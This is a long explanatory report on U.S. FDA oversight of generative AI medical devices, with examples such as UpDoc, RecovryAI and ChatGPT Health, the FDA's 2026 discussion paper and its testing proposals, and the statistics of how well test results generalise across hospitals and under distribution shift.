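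The laboratory is only a supplier, so the pneumonia company must prove that the whole product works, including the model it bought. If the laboratory retrains the model and the readings change, the company has to assess the new version and decide whether it needs a new application, so it would be wise to require a frozen version in its contract. The company also relies on the laboratory to volunteer information about the training data. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggested that model developers could file this information confidentially with the agency, but MedTech Dive reports that filing would be voluntary.

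### Three products near the line

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate space in its chatbot for health questions, the day after the FDA released its guidance. Users can connect medical records and fitness apps, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) lists explaining laboratory results and interpreting data from wearables among the product's uses. OpenAI states that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", which closely follows the wording of the legal definition of a device. OpenAI evaluates the underlying model with HealthBench, a set of tests it created with physicians, but no regulator required this.

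McCarty (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide*, suggested that professional use of ChatGPT Health could attract the FDA's attention. Use by patients looks like the harder case, because the exemption can cover software that advises doctors but not patients. OpenAI's position therefore depends on ChatGPT Health's stated purpose. Explaining a blood test in plain language is probably consistent with that purpose, but telling a user which disease the result points to is much closer to diagnosis, and a conversation can easily move from one to the other.

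RecovryAI, by contrast, sought FDA authorization from the start. Its physician-prescribed assistant talks to patients at home after a hip or knee replacement and alerts the care team if recovery seems to be going wrong. In March 2026 RecovryAI announced that the assistant had received a breakthrough designation, which does not reduce the evidence required for authorization. Later that year the company reported that 525 patients at orthopedic centers in Arizona, Kansas and Maryland had completed its main study. Three physicians are to judge each of the more than 43,200 resulting conversations without seeing the others' assessments. The main result will be how often the assistant agrees with experienced surgeons. When it reported that the patients had completed the study, RecovryAI had not yet filed its De Novo application.

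Because the intended use is narrow, RecovryAI can say who the patients are, what the assistant should decide and what counts as an error. But the patients averaged about 82 conversations each, so the 43,200 conversations are less varied than if each had come from a different patient. Agreement with surgeons also doesn't show that patients recover better. Few of the patients will have had rare complications, so the company added about 1,500 simulated conversations based on real ones. These can reveal failures that the company thought to simulate.

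#### What the FDA cleared when it cleared UpDoc

The law firm McGuireWoods reports that in June 2026 the company UpDoc announced clearance of what it described as the first medical device software to use "patient-facing large language models". UpDoc presented the product as a platform that lets clinicians deploy AI agents for various care tasks. The FDA had cleared it in December 2025 under the number K253281.

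The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for that number describes a much narrower product and does not mention a language model. The product is prescription software that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A clinician sets the starting dose, the maximum, the blood glucose targets and the rules for changing the dose. Patients report their readings, meals and symptoms by typing, tapping or speaking to the "UpDoc Agent", and a separate component calculates the next dose from the clinician's rules. UpDoc can make certain updates without a new application, but only if the dosing logic stays deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose.

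The FDA compared UpDoc with d-Nav, an older insulin calculator without a conversational agent. Its summary reads "Not applicable" under "Clinical Studies". The evidence it describes is software documentation and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely. UpDoc's own summary, published with the clearance letter by the FDA (2025), confirms that the company did no clinical testing for the application. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* (2026) reports that UpDoc's founders had earlier led a randomized trial of a voice assistant for insulin dosing, but the clearance was not based on that trial.

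A fixed dosing rule prevents the model from inventing a dose, but not from passing on a wrong number. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the agent records 150, the calculator will apply the rule correctly to the wrong reading. The clinician's limits reduce the danger, and by default no single change can exceed 20%. Neither public summary gives an error rate for spoken or typed entries, or results for different accents. UpDoc's plan for updates also allows it to add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin and classes them as improvements to the user interface, although speakers of a new language are a new population for a language model. The application may contain tests of all this, but it is confidential.

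UpDoc's claim seems to conflict with official statements. The Congressional Research Service wrote on June 10, 2026, before UpDoc's announcement, that the FDA did not appear to have authorized any generative AI device. But in September, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the agency still had not authorized any. The most likely explanation is that UpDoc and the officials were counting different things. UpDoc says its product contains a language model, but the function the FDA cleared is a dose calculation that doesn't depend on one. A generative AI device relies on the model for its medical function, as RecovryAI's assistant does when it decides whether a patient is recovering normally. The FDA has not publicly explained the difference this way, so this is an inference.

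UpDoc is therefore poor evidence that a general-purpose model can pass FDA review on its medical judgment. It passed, as Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* puts it, "by keeping the model away from the decisions".

### Should the last company in the chain carry the duty?

There is a good case for placing the duty on the maker of the finished product. Unlike the laboratory that trained the model, that company knows who will use the product, what they will enter and what happens after an error, so it can find suitable hospitals and test the right task. Testing the model alone would also miss much of what determines safety in a product like UpDoc, including the dose limits and the instruction to seek help when a patient reports an unexpected symptom. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), which draws on the views of model providers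 among others, asks the FDA to keep software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device outside its device rules.

The drawback is that the duty depends on what a company says its product is for, even though the harm depends on how people use it. OpenAI counted more than 230 million people a week asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. RecovryAI spent 15 months studying 525 patients because it claimed a medical purpose. Companies therefore have an incentive to avoid medical claims, and they respond to it. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

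Mental health is the clearest example. Steptoe notes that the FDA has authorized no AI device for it, although OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. About a dozen lawsuits over ChatGPT's alleged role in suicides and other harm are proceeding together in San Francisco, and Illinois has banned therapy provided by AI. Lawsuits may make developers more careful, but they come after the harm and don't require anyone to test a model on people like those who will use it.

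Some critics want the FDA to consider more than how companies market their chatbots. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic illness, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies sell them for health. That would close the gap in coverage, but the FDA would still have to decide what a chatbot maker must prove. A developer could reasonably start by gathering a representative sample of the health questions people already ask and having doctors grade the answers. It would be much harder to set a passing standard that covers a question about a blood test, a photograph of a rash and a conversation about suicide.

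## The FDA's 2026 proposal for testing generative AI devices

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that depend on a model that generates text, images or other content. Makers normally test software by running it on a representative sample of inputs and checking the outputs. The agency concedes that this method may not suit these devices because "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

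A medical chatbot is hard to test partly because the range of possible inputs is so large, but also because its maker often doesn't know the deployment distribution, the mix of inputs that users will actually send. Size alone would be manageable, since the precision of a random sample depends on how many people are in it and hardly at all on the size of the population. A pollster can survey a country of 300 million by questioning a thousand people. The pneumonia company can similarly sample X-rays from the kind of emergency department it hopes to sell to. But before a chatbot launches, users haven't sent it any messages to sample. Recordings of other conversations are a poor substitute, because each reply shapes the user's next message. The most dangerous inputs may also be too rare to appear in a sample of a few thousand.

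The FDA's alternative, outlined in its paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is to test a device's general abilities, confirm the results under realistic conditions, and keep checking after sale. The agency states on its web page for the paper that it is not guidance, does not set out the evidence the FDA expects in applications, and leaves open whether the law already allows the ideas in it. Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away. After a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, key guidance took years, but companies had the first predetermined change control plans by 2020, before Congress wrote such plans into law. Companies may again learn the FDA's approach from individual decisions before formal policy appears.

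### Placing a device on the risk grid

A hypothetical phone app talks to people with chest pain and advises them to call an ambulance, see a doctor or rest at home. It runs on a general-purpose model licensed from an AI laboratory. The FDA would first ask what the app does and how much harm a wrong answer could cause.

The answers place the app on a grid with two axes. The activity axis has four levels: giving information without directing anyone, giving information that directs action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other axis runs from limited to severe consequences. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department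 ranks high, even though the software only provides information. Among software that acts alone, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The FDA would consider more than the wording of an answer. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), from a health care law firm, notes that an output can direct action without words such as "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not change this. The FDA may rate advice to patients as riskier than the same advice to doctors, because patients are less able to check it. The agency would also consider where a conversation is likely to go. For example, the app might start by explaining angina and, six messages later, tell a frightened user to lie down and wait.

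The grid applies only to products that are already devices and, as Covington points out, doesn't help decide whether a product is one. It therefore doesn't resolve the worry that companies can avoid regulation by describing their chatbots carefully. The FDA also hasn't explained how the grid relates to the three device classes or how much evidence each part of it would require. The maker of the chest-pain app can predict that it would need more evidence than the maker of a poison ivy app, but can't tell how much more.

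In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk, which considers both the probability and the severity of harm. On this reading, less human oversight means a higher probability that an error causes harm. The level of oversight is a rough measure of risk because it leaves out how often the model is wrong. If doctors have stopped checking a supervised tool that often errs, it could be more dangerous than an autonomous tool that rarely does.

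### Ten abilities to test

The FDA calls the main laboratory stage benchmarking, which means running the device through standard, reusable tests without exposing patients to it. Innolitics lists ten elements, and a maker would choose among them based on the device's use and risk. The right-hand column applies them to the chest-pain app.

| Element | What the tests would examine | A test of the chest-pain app |
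|---|---|---|
| Recognition of danger and escalation | Delay before urgent advice, false reassurance, needless alarm | A user mentions arm pain only in the fifth message |
| Staying within scope | Manipulation, gradual drift, needless refusals | A user asks the app to adjust a heart medicine |
| Uncertainty and deferral | False confidence | Symptoms fit both a heart attack and heartburn |
| Clinical knowledge | Guidelines, drug interactions, special populations | A user is pregnant |
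| Gathering information | Follow-up questions, settling too early on one explanation | A user reports only "tightness" |
| Quantitative analysis | Doses, unit conversions, implausible values | A user enters a pulse of 700 |
| Communication | Plain language, empathy, coercion, over-trust | A user is panicking |
| Robustness | Repeated runs, rewording, order of facts, long conversations | The same heart attack, described 20 ways |
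| Subgroup performance | Demographics, dialects, accents, literacy | The same symptoms, from users with different accents |
| Agentic abilities, for devices that carry out tasks | Safe planning, tool errors, human approval before irreversible steps | A version that can call the ambulance itself |

The escalation tests penalize both missed emergencies and false alarms. If they penalized only missed emergencies, an app could avoid any penalty by sending every user to the hospital. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users have an emergency, and a more selective app sends 19 of them to the hospital along with 300 users who don't have one. Only about one in 17 of the people it sends would need to go. The FDA lists patient anxiety, unnecessary care and loss of trust among the harms of false alarms.

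The robustness and subgroup elements come closest to external validation. Suppose the maker writes one heart-attack case in 20 different wordings and runs each ten times, and the app recommends an ambulance in 190 of the 200 conversations (95%). If the ten failures are scattered across the wordings, any user has a small chance of bad advice. But they might all come from the version in which the user says "a bit of indigestion", and then the app fails everyone who describes a heart attack that way. The maker has to report results separately for each wording to tell which happened, and for each accent to find out whether the app has trouble with one.

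These tests help show whether a model behaves acceptably on whatever a user gives it, which the older rules for X-ray software hardly cover. But they include only variations that a tester thought of. A model that passes with 20 wordings is more likely to pass with a similar 21st, and users will come up with wordings that aren't similar. A model can also give the same bad advice in response to every variation. Innolitics' list of conditions under these two elements doesn't mention different hospitals, so evidence from new sites would have to come mostly from the later, clinical stage.

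#### Who sets and marks the exam

The FDA expects makers to set the scope, scoring rules and passing standards in advance, and to use graders independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. A language model used as a grader would need the same independence. Innolitics suggests that experts could grade 1,000 reports and use them to train a model that grades the other 9,000. Innolitics sells this kind of work and so has an interest in promoting it, but the approach could still save experts' time. The grading model and the device's model might share a blind spot, in which case the grader would approve mistakes it should catch. Human experts would therefore need to keep checking a random sample of its grades that includes enough rare, dangerous cases.

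Lenz's more basic complaint is that the FDA asks for preset passing standards but doesn't explain how a maker should derive them for a device whose answers vary. Nobody has settled whether the chest-pain app should catch 95% or 99% of emergencies, or how many needless ambulance calls are acceptable for each extra heart attack it catches.

The FDA also names three problems with public tests: contamination, when test questions have entered a model's training data; saturation, when models score too high for the test to distinguish them; and poor representation of real use. At an advisory committee meeting on generative AI, an FDA scientist, Dr. Badano, had already warned that a model can score well on a benchmark by fitting one particular set of data. Contamination is especially hard for the app's maker to rule out, because a company that licenses a model trained on enormous quantities of text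 usually can't check whether its test cases were in the training data. The pneumonia company, by contrast, knows which hospitals supplied its training images and can test elsewhere.

Under one remedy being discussed, outside organizations would keep test data hidden from both makers and laboratories. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, reports that the FDA asks whether these organizations could also run or assess parts of the testing. This would restore some of the independence that external validation requires. It would do less to make the tests representative, since the hidden cases could still differ from the ones users bring.

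### Confirming the results in practice

A device that passes the benchmarks would go on to what the FDA calls clinical confirmation. The agency describes five methods, in rising order of rigor and patient exposure, and doesn't think every device would need a prospective study. For the chest-pain app they might work like this:

- Retrospective evaluation: the maker runs the app on past calls to nurse helplines that supplied no development data. This uses real patients' words, but the app can't ask those callers its own questions.
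- Shadow deployment: the app follows live helpline calls while the maker keeps its advice hidden from nurses and callers. Its data are current, but the nurse still chooses the questions.
- Standardized patients: trained actors play people with heart attacks, panic attacks or indigestion. They can respond to whatever the app asks, though only as people whom the testers have imagined.
- Clinician adjudication: emergency doctors judge the app's handling of real cases, perhaps without knowing whether the advice came from the app or from a nurse.
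- Prospective study: patients use the app, and researchers follow what happens to them. The maker might randomly assign some people to the app and others to ordinary care.

The helpline methods are the closest to traditional external validation. Their main weakness is that a conversation depends on the app conducting it, whereas an X-ray stays the same whichever network reads it. Seeing how real patients respond to the app requires letting them talk to it.

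The maker also needs something to compare the app with. When a question has no single correct answer, the FDA suggests using the consensus of qualified clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. It also asks whether the app should sometimes be compared with the care people would get without it, including no care. This choice could decide the result, because an app that performs worse than an emergency doctor may still do better than a worried person alone at night. But the comparison with no care is fair only if the app's users would not otherwise have called a doctor.

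Testing the app on live users requires a large sample. If the app correctly sends 196 of 200 people with emergencies to the hospital, its sensitivity is 98%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 95% to 99%. If one user in 50 has an emergency, finding those 200 people takes about 10,000 users. The FDA acknowledges that these studies may lack the statistical power of traditional ones and asks how makers should choose sample sizes. Retrospective data could supply more emergencies more easily. A maker might sensibly use old calls to estimate how often the app misses emergencies, and a smaller live study to see whether patients understand and follow its advice.

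### The comparison with a medical license

The FDA modeled the outline of this scheme on how doctors qualify. According to Innolitics, the agency cites a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* (2026), an article by Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* (2026), and work by Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025). Eglovitch quotes the FDA's summary of two recent studies, which found generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device rules and proposed exams, supervised practice, regular re-evaluation and public reporting instead. The FDA would apply the idea within device law, so a maker would still seek authorization for one product with a stated use.

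The approach is attractive because medicine already trusts doctors whom nobody has tested on every case. A licensing exam contains a few hundred questions, and supervisors watch a new doctor treat a small share of the patients that doctor will ever see. If limited testing is enough for a person with open-ended duties, perhaps it can be enough for software.

Competence generalizes differently in people than in models. Someone who can work out a drug dose for a patient with failing kidneys has almost certainly learned to read a chart and to notice when a patient is struggling to breathe. Examiners don't test many such abilities because nearly every candidate has them. They have also seen generations of graduates go into practice, so they know roughly what a pass predicts. A model's correct answer to the dosing question is weaker evidence that it has these other abilities, and the answer may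 change when the same facts are given in a different order. The FDA's robustness tests do the equivalent of asking a candidate one question ten times in different words, which no medical board does. This suggests that the agency doesn't fully trust the analogy between testing models and examining doctors either.

Doctors' mistakes are also more varied. An error that one doctor tends to make affects that doctor's patients, and a colleague may catch it, but any flaw in the chest-pain app is present in every copy at once.

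None of this rules out competency testing, and the FDA would not rely on the exam alone. But live confirmation can cover only a modest number of cases, so the FDA would have to infer a device's performance on all other cases mostly from the benchmarks. The analogy with doctors is least reliable for that inference.

### The laboratory behind the device

The FDA would evaluate the finished product "and not the foundation model standing alone". The same model can behave differently in two products because they give it different instructions, retrieve different documents, and have different safety filters and screens. Even if the laboratory reports that its model scored 97% on a medical exam, the maker of the chest-pain app would still have to test the app. Passing results for the app wouldn't cover the chatbot that the laboratory sells to the public.

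The app's maker nonetheless needs information that only the laboratory has. The FDA already runs a Device Master File program, through which a supplier can send the agency confidential details about a component. It asks whether model developers should use the program too. According to Hall Render, a file could hold:

- the model's architecture and the origins of its training data
- its supported uses, known limitations and ways of failing
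- health-related test results, including results for subgroups
- its safety measures, the availability of audit logs, and commitments about updates

With the laboratory's permission, the app's maker could refer to the file in its application, and the FDA could read it without either company publishing it. The file would not authorize the model for any medical use, but it could help a reviewer judge whether the app's test cases had leaked into the training data, which the maker may be unable to check. Hospitals would learn nothing from the file, and the maker might not see it either, in which case it couldn't use the contents to design better tests.

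Filing would be voluntary, and the FDA recognizes that laboratories have "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics thinks helping customers through FDA review could become a selling point. That seems plausible for a laboratory that wants medical business, but less so for one that earns little from it.

#### When the laboratory changes the model

When a supplier updates its model, a device built on that model can change even if the device's maker has done nothing. The FDA asks what contracts and technical controls would let a maker detect such changes and respond. The chest-pain company could pay for a fixed version of the model and for advance notice of any replacement, then rerun the original benchmarks on the new version and compare the scores. In 2024, Innolitics proposed a stricter safeguard to the FDA, which was to repeat a performance test every night in case a supplier changes the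 model without announcing it.

Rerunning the tests is a good way to catch the failures they cover, but an update could leave all ten scores intact and still break the app for people whose phrasing isn't among the 20 wordings. A predetermined change control plan isn't an easy solution because, as Hall Render notes, changes to generative systems may be hard to specify fully in advance. The app's maker can promise to repeat certain tests after each update, but it can't describe an update that the laboratory hasn't designed yet.

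### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA's most important question is whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors it more closely in use. The agency describes three kinds of monitoring: repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and after changes, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for drift in the inputs or the device's performance. It also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this work, and how to evaluate those systems.

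Innolitics argues strongly for the trade, and in February 2026 it restated its own proposal for a 90/10 split between premarket and postmarket work. It says a premarket study measures one version of a device on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything, while monitoring continues as the device and its users change. There is also a good statistical argument for the trade, because the maker has to guess at the deployment distribution before launch and can observe it only afterward.

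When monitoring replaces testing before sale, patients encounter the failures first, and some failures are hard to see even then. If the chest-pain app held 100,000 conversations a month and wrongly reassured someone with a heart attack in one of every 5,000, it would fail 20 people a month. Clinicians who reviewed 1,000 conversations chosen at random would have less than a one-in-five chance of finding even one of them. They could improve the odds by concentrating on conversations in which the app advised rest. But the transcript may look reasonable, and the maker will learn of the heart attack only if someone connects the conversation to a hospital record. Monitoring is therefore a poor replacement for testing a device like this before sale. It makes more sense where errors are frequent enough to count, quickly visible and reversible.

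Lenz doubts that the FDA will embrace the trade. The agency accepted the principle in earlier guidance on weighing benefits and risks, but in her experience it has been reluctant to apply it. She also thinks the FDA may need additional legal authority for the new monitoring ideas. The current quality rules require new checks when a device's design changes, but a generative device's performance might drift without any change by its maker.

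#### A pilot that already relies on monitoring

A separate FDA pilot called TEMPO lets some companies supply devices before authorization. It predates the discussion paper, and the law firm Duane Morris traces it to a Federal Register notice of December 8, 2025. The FDA says on its page for participants that it intends not to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorization, for selected manufacturers when their devices are used in care under ACCESS, a Medicare payment model for chronic conditions. According to McDermott's *FDA launches TEMPO pilot*, companies can also ask for relief from informed consent obligations. In return, participants must collect data during use, share them with the FDA and later apply for authorization.

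The agency expects to admit about ten manufacturers in each clinical area and to exclude devices with a potential for serious risk. ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* notes that the FDA has not specified the threshold for serious risk or how much evidence a manufacturer needs to be admitted. The chest-pain app would probably exceed any reasonable threshold.

The glucose-monitor company Dexcom became the first participant in the pilot in July 2026. Three others had joined by August 21, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. Cadence Solutions has a tool for managing blood pressure medication, and SonderMind is developing an app for depression and anxiety. Limbic is developing Unpacked, a talking AI system that gives cognitive behavioral therapy to people on Medicare who have significant depression or anxiety. Patients could therefore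 receive AI therapy under an FDA program even though the agency has not authorized any AI device for mental health.

Innolitics counts seven peer-reviewed papers for Limbic, including a randomized, double-blind evaluation of its therapy agents in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. The public record doesn't show what evidence the FDA reviewed. Data from the pilot should show how the product works for the patients who receive it, but Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 and over, so those data will be weak evidence about 25-year-olds. SonderMind's results will have a similar gap because, according to MedTech Dive, its app is not meant for people experiencing suicidality, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder.

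### What the commenters want

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *GenAI*. Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that they are best equipped to evaluate the tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Developers are best equipped to evaluate the model and run the main tests, but less so to evaluate how a device performs at a particular hospital, where they may never see the patients' records. Some local validation will therefore probably fall to hospitals, whoever is legally responsible.

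Business groups worry more about delay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls the two-axis grid "a meaningful conceptual advance" and wants the FDA to refine it and use it when setting expectations for evidence. The Chamber warns that a badly calibrated framework could discourage investment and keep useful tools from patients.

Respondents to earlier consultations were more sharply divided. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that AdvaMed, the device industry's lobby group, thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market. When the FDA asked separately about monitoring AI devices in use, MedTech Dive found that patients wanted stronger reporting and medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring. Industry groups opposed universal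 requirements for monitoring after sale.

That opposition matters for the trade the FDA is considering, because if the agency accepted less evidence before sale but left monitoring largely up to companies, it could end up with less evidence overall. The chest-pain app's maker would get it to market more easily, and the FDA might not learn which users the app hadn't worked for.

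## What a test result implies for data that were not tested

Whether the FDA can safely accept less evidence before sale depends partly on what a test can establish about patients who weren't in it. If the pneumonia company runs its frozen model on 10,000 random X-rays from one hospital, the measured error rate has at least a 95% chance of being within about 1.4 percentage points of the model's true error rate there. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies however simple or complex the model is. But *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains that neither the inequality nor the usual guarantee built on it holds when the new cases come from somewhere else.

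Any conclusion about a second hospital therefore requires an additional assumption. Which assumptions are reasonable depends on how the two hospitals differ.

### What can differ between two hospitals

Distribution shift can involve several changes, and they need different remedies:

- The mix of inputs changes. Severe pneumonia may be more common at one hospital, though any given image means the same thing at both. The technical name is covariate shift.
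- The frequency of disease changes. Patients with pneumonia look alike at both hospitals, and so do patients without it, but the share who have it differs.
- The link between image and disease changes. Different features of the image go with pneumonia, or radiologists define pneumonia differently.

A change in the mix of inputs can alter sensitivity even if the software and the disease stay the same. Suppose the software flags 95% of severe pneumonias and 70% of mild ones. If 80% of a hospital's pneumonia patients have severe disease, the software's sensitivity there is 90%. At a clinic where only 20% do, it is 75%.

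A change in how common a disease is doesn't affect sensitivity or specificity, but it does change how often a positive result is correct. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, a positive result is correct 69% of the time at a hospital where 20% of patients have pneumonia, but only 8% of the time at a clinic where 1% do.

The company can recalibrate the risk estimates using only the new prevalence, but only if sick patients look the same in both places and healthy patients do too. An image that gets a 50% risk at the hospital, where prevalence is 20%, should then get about 4% at the clinic, where prevalence is 1%.

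Accuracy suffers most when the link between the inputs and the correct diagnosis changes. For example, crude software that flags every X-ray from a portable machine would have 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity at a hospital where staff use that machine for 60% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others. At a second hospital, where staff use it for 30% of both groups, a flag would carry no information about pneumonia. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes such inputs as having two parts, one with a stable relation to the label and one whose relation changes.

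Changes in prevalence and appearance often occur together. *Beyond Calibration* (Raythatha, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied CT scans for traumatic bowel injury, which is rare, often fatal, and looks different from one scan to the next. Correcting only for prevalence would not account for this variation in appearance.

### The hospital as the unit of sampling

One way around the problem is to stop asking what changes between hospitals and measure how much the results vary. Suppose the company tests its frozen model at five new hospitals, each with 400 pneumonia patients, and finds sensitivities of 84%, 82%, 79%, 74% and 71%. The average is 78%. How precise that figure is depends on the question:

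| Question | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| What is the sensitivity, treating all 2,000 patients as if they came from one hospital? | 76% to 80% |
| What is the average sensitivity across hospitals like these? | 71% to 85% |
| What will the sensitivity be at the next hospital? | 61% to 95% |

A hospital deciding whether to buy the software needs the answer to the last question. The formulas for the last two rows are:

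Average across hospitals: m ± t × s × √(1/k)

Next hospital: m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

Here m is the average (78), s is the standard deviation of the five results (5.4), and k is the number of hospitals. The multiplier t comes from a statistical table and is larger when there are few hospitals; for five it is 2.78. The 1/k accounts for uncertainty about the average, which shrinks as the company adds hospitals, while the 1 accounts for the differences between hospitals, which remain. With 50 hospitals and the same spread, the interval for the average would narrow to about 76% to 80%, but the interval for the next hospital would still run from 67% to 89%.

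The FDA's 2025 draft gives three as an example of the number of hospitals. With three hospitals and the same spread, the interval for the next hospital would start at 51% and end above 100%, because three results give almost no information about how much hospitals vary.

Researchers who combine published studies use a refined version, proposed by Higgins and colleagues. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* gives this interval, which counts only the variation between sites that exceeds what chance within each site would produce. It also uses a larger multiplier, 3.18 for five sites, because five results give only a rough estimate of the spread. If none of the spread in the example came from chance within sites, the interval would be 59% to 97%.

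Both versions assume that the next hospital resembles a random draw from the same group as the first five. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* formalizes this assumption as exchangeability, which roughly means that before seeing any results, nobody has a reason to expect the next hospital to do better or worse than the others. The assumption is often doubtful, because hospitals that agree to take part in studies tend to have research staff and good digital archives, and the next customer may be a rural clinic with neither.

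*When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* points out that the formulas also assume results across hospitals follow a bell curve. If most hospitals cluster near 80% and a few with unusual scanners fall to 40%, a sample of five will probably include none of the low ones. Even when the assumptions hold, the 95% is an average over many hypothetical sets of five hospitals, and a company that happens to recruit five similar ones will get an interval that is too narrow. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* advises caution for this kind of reason.

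The unit of sampling is harder to define for a general-purpose model. A company could in principle draw hospitals at random from a finite list of those in the United States, but nobody has a list of the tasks people might give a chatbot. Some users also look for inputs that make it fail, so their inputs are not a random draw. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) describes a separate line of theory for such cases, in which researchers try to bound the error under the worst possible shift. Such bounds are much harder to get and usually require restrictions on what the adversary can do.

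### A limit on the error at a new hospital

The interval for the next hospital needs labelled results from several hospitals. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked what a developer can conclude from labelled data at one place, the source, and mostly unlabelled data at another, the target. For models that answer yes or no, they proved that:

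target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The source error is the share of cases the model gets wrong at its home hospital. The divergence depends on how often two models disagree at each hospital, where both models come from the family the developer is choosing from, such as all networks of a given design. Half the divergence is the largest difference, for any pair of models, between the share of X-rays they disagree on at the home hospital and the share at the new one. If two networks disagree on 2% of X-rays at the home hospital and 17% at the new one, half the divergence is at least 15 percentage points.

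The remaining term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single model in the family has at the two hospitals.

A numerical example shows why the limit holds. Suppose the company's model is wrong on 8% of cases at home, half the divergence is 15 points, and the compromise model is wrong on 1% of cases at home and 2% at the new hospital. Two yes-or-no models can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so these two disagree on at most 9% of X-rays at home. By the definition of divergence, that rate can be at most 15 points higher at the new hospital, or 24%. The company's model can be wrong there only where the compromise model is wrong (2%) or where the two disagree (24%), so its error is at most 26%.

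The company can estimate the divergence from unlabelled X-rays, but it can't estimate λ without labels from the new hospital. Suppose both hospitals have identical images, and 12% of them show a faint shadow that radiologists at the first hospital call normal and those at the second call pneumonia. The divergence is zero, but any model will misclassify each of those images at one hospital or the other, so λ is at least 12%. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the general point that reducing the divergence may not help if no model does well in both places. If the company had enough labels from the new hospital to estimate λ, it could instead use them to measure its model's error there directly.

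The limit is also too loose to use as a forecast. Its full form includes an extra term for estimating the divergence from a finite sample, and this term grows with the complexity of the family. For a simple formula that adds up nine weighted facts about each patient, the extra term is about 57 percentage points at 95% confidence with 10,000 unlabelled patients from each hospital, and still about 7 points with a million from each. For a large neural network, the total will usually exceed 100%, so the limit rules nothing out. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, note that computing the divergence can take exponential time even for simple weighted sums. Ben-David and colleagues showed how to approximate it by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart.

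Such classifiers often succeed in medicine. HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI* summarizes a June 2026 study in which Kömen and colleagues examined pathology foundation models, which turn images of tissue into lists of numbers for other software to use. For every model they tried, they could use the numbers to identify the medical center that most images came from, image by image. A diagnostic tool built on those numbers could therefore learn to treat a center's staining or scanner as a sign of disease. The divergence can't be used to tell whether it has done so, because the divergence covers every model in the family, including ones the company would never choose.

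### Equal scores, different models

The divergence is large when models that agree on data like their training data disagree on other data, and ordinary training routinely produces such models. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data. The process returns one of these models more or less arbitrarily, though they may perform very differently on another kind of data.

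One of their examples is an epidemic. In a standard model of infection, early cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast people infect others and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early case counts are enough to estimate this rate, but not β and D separately. Cases grow at a rate of 0.1 a day both when β = 0.6 and D = 2 and when β = 0.15 and D = 20, so the two pairs fit the first weeks equally well. But in a city of a million people, about 15,000 would be infected at the peak with the first pair and about 300,000 with the second.

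D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in software that grades diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the eye. They trained ten copies that differed only in the random numbers used to start the last phase of training. The copies performed about equally well on the standard test set of 3,712 images, but their AUCs varied more than chance would easily explain on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Two copies with nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types had clearly different calibration on the new one.

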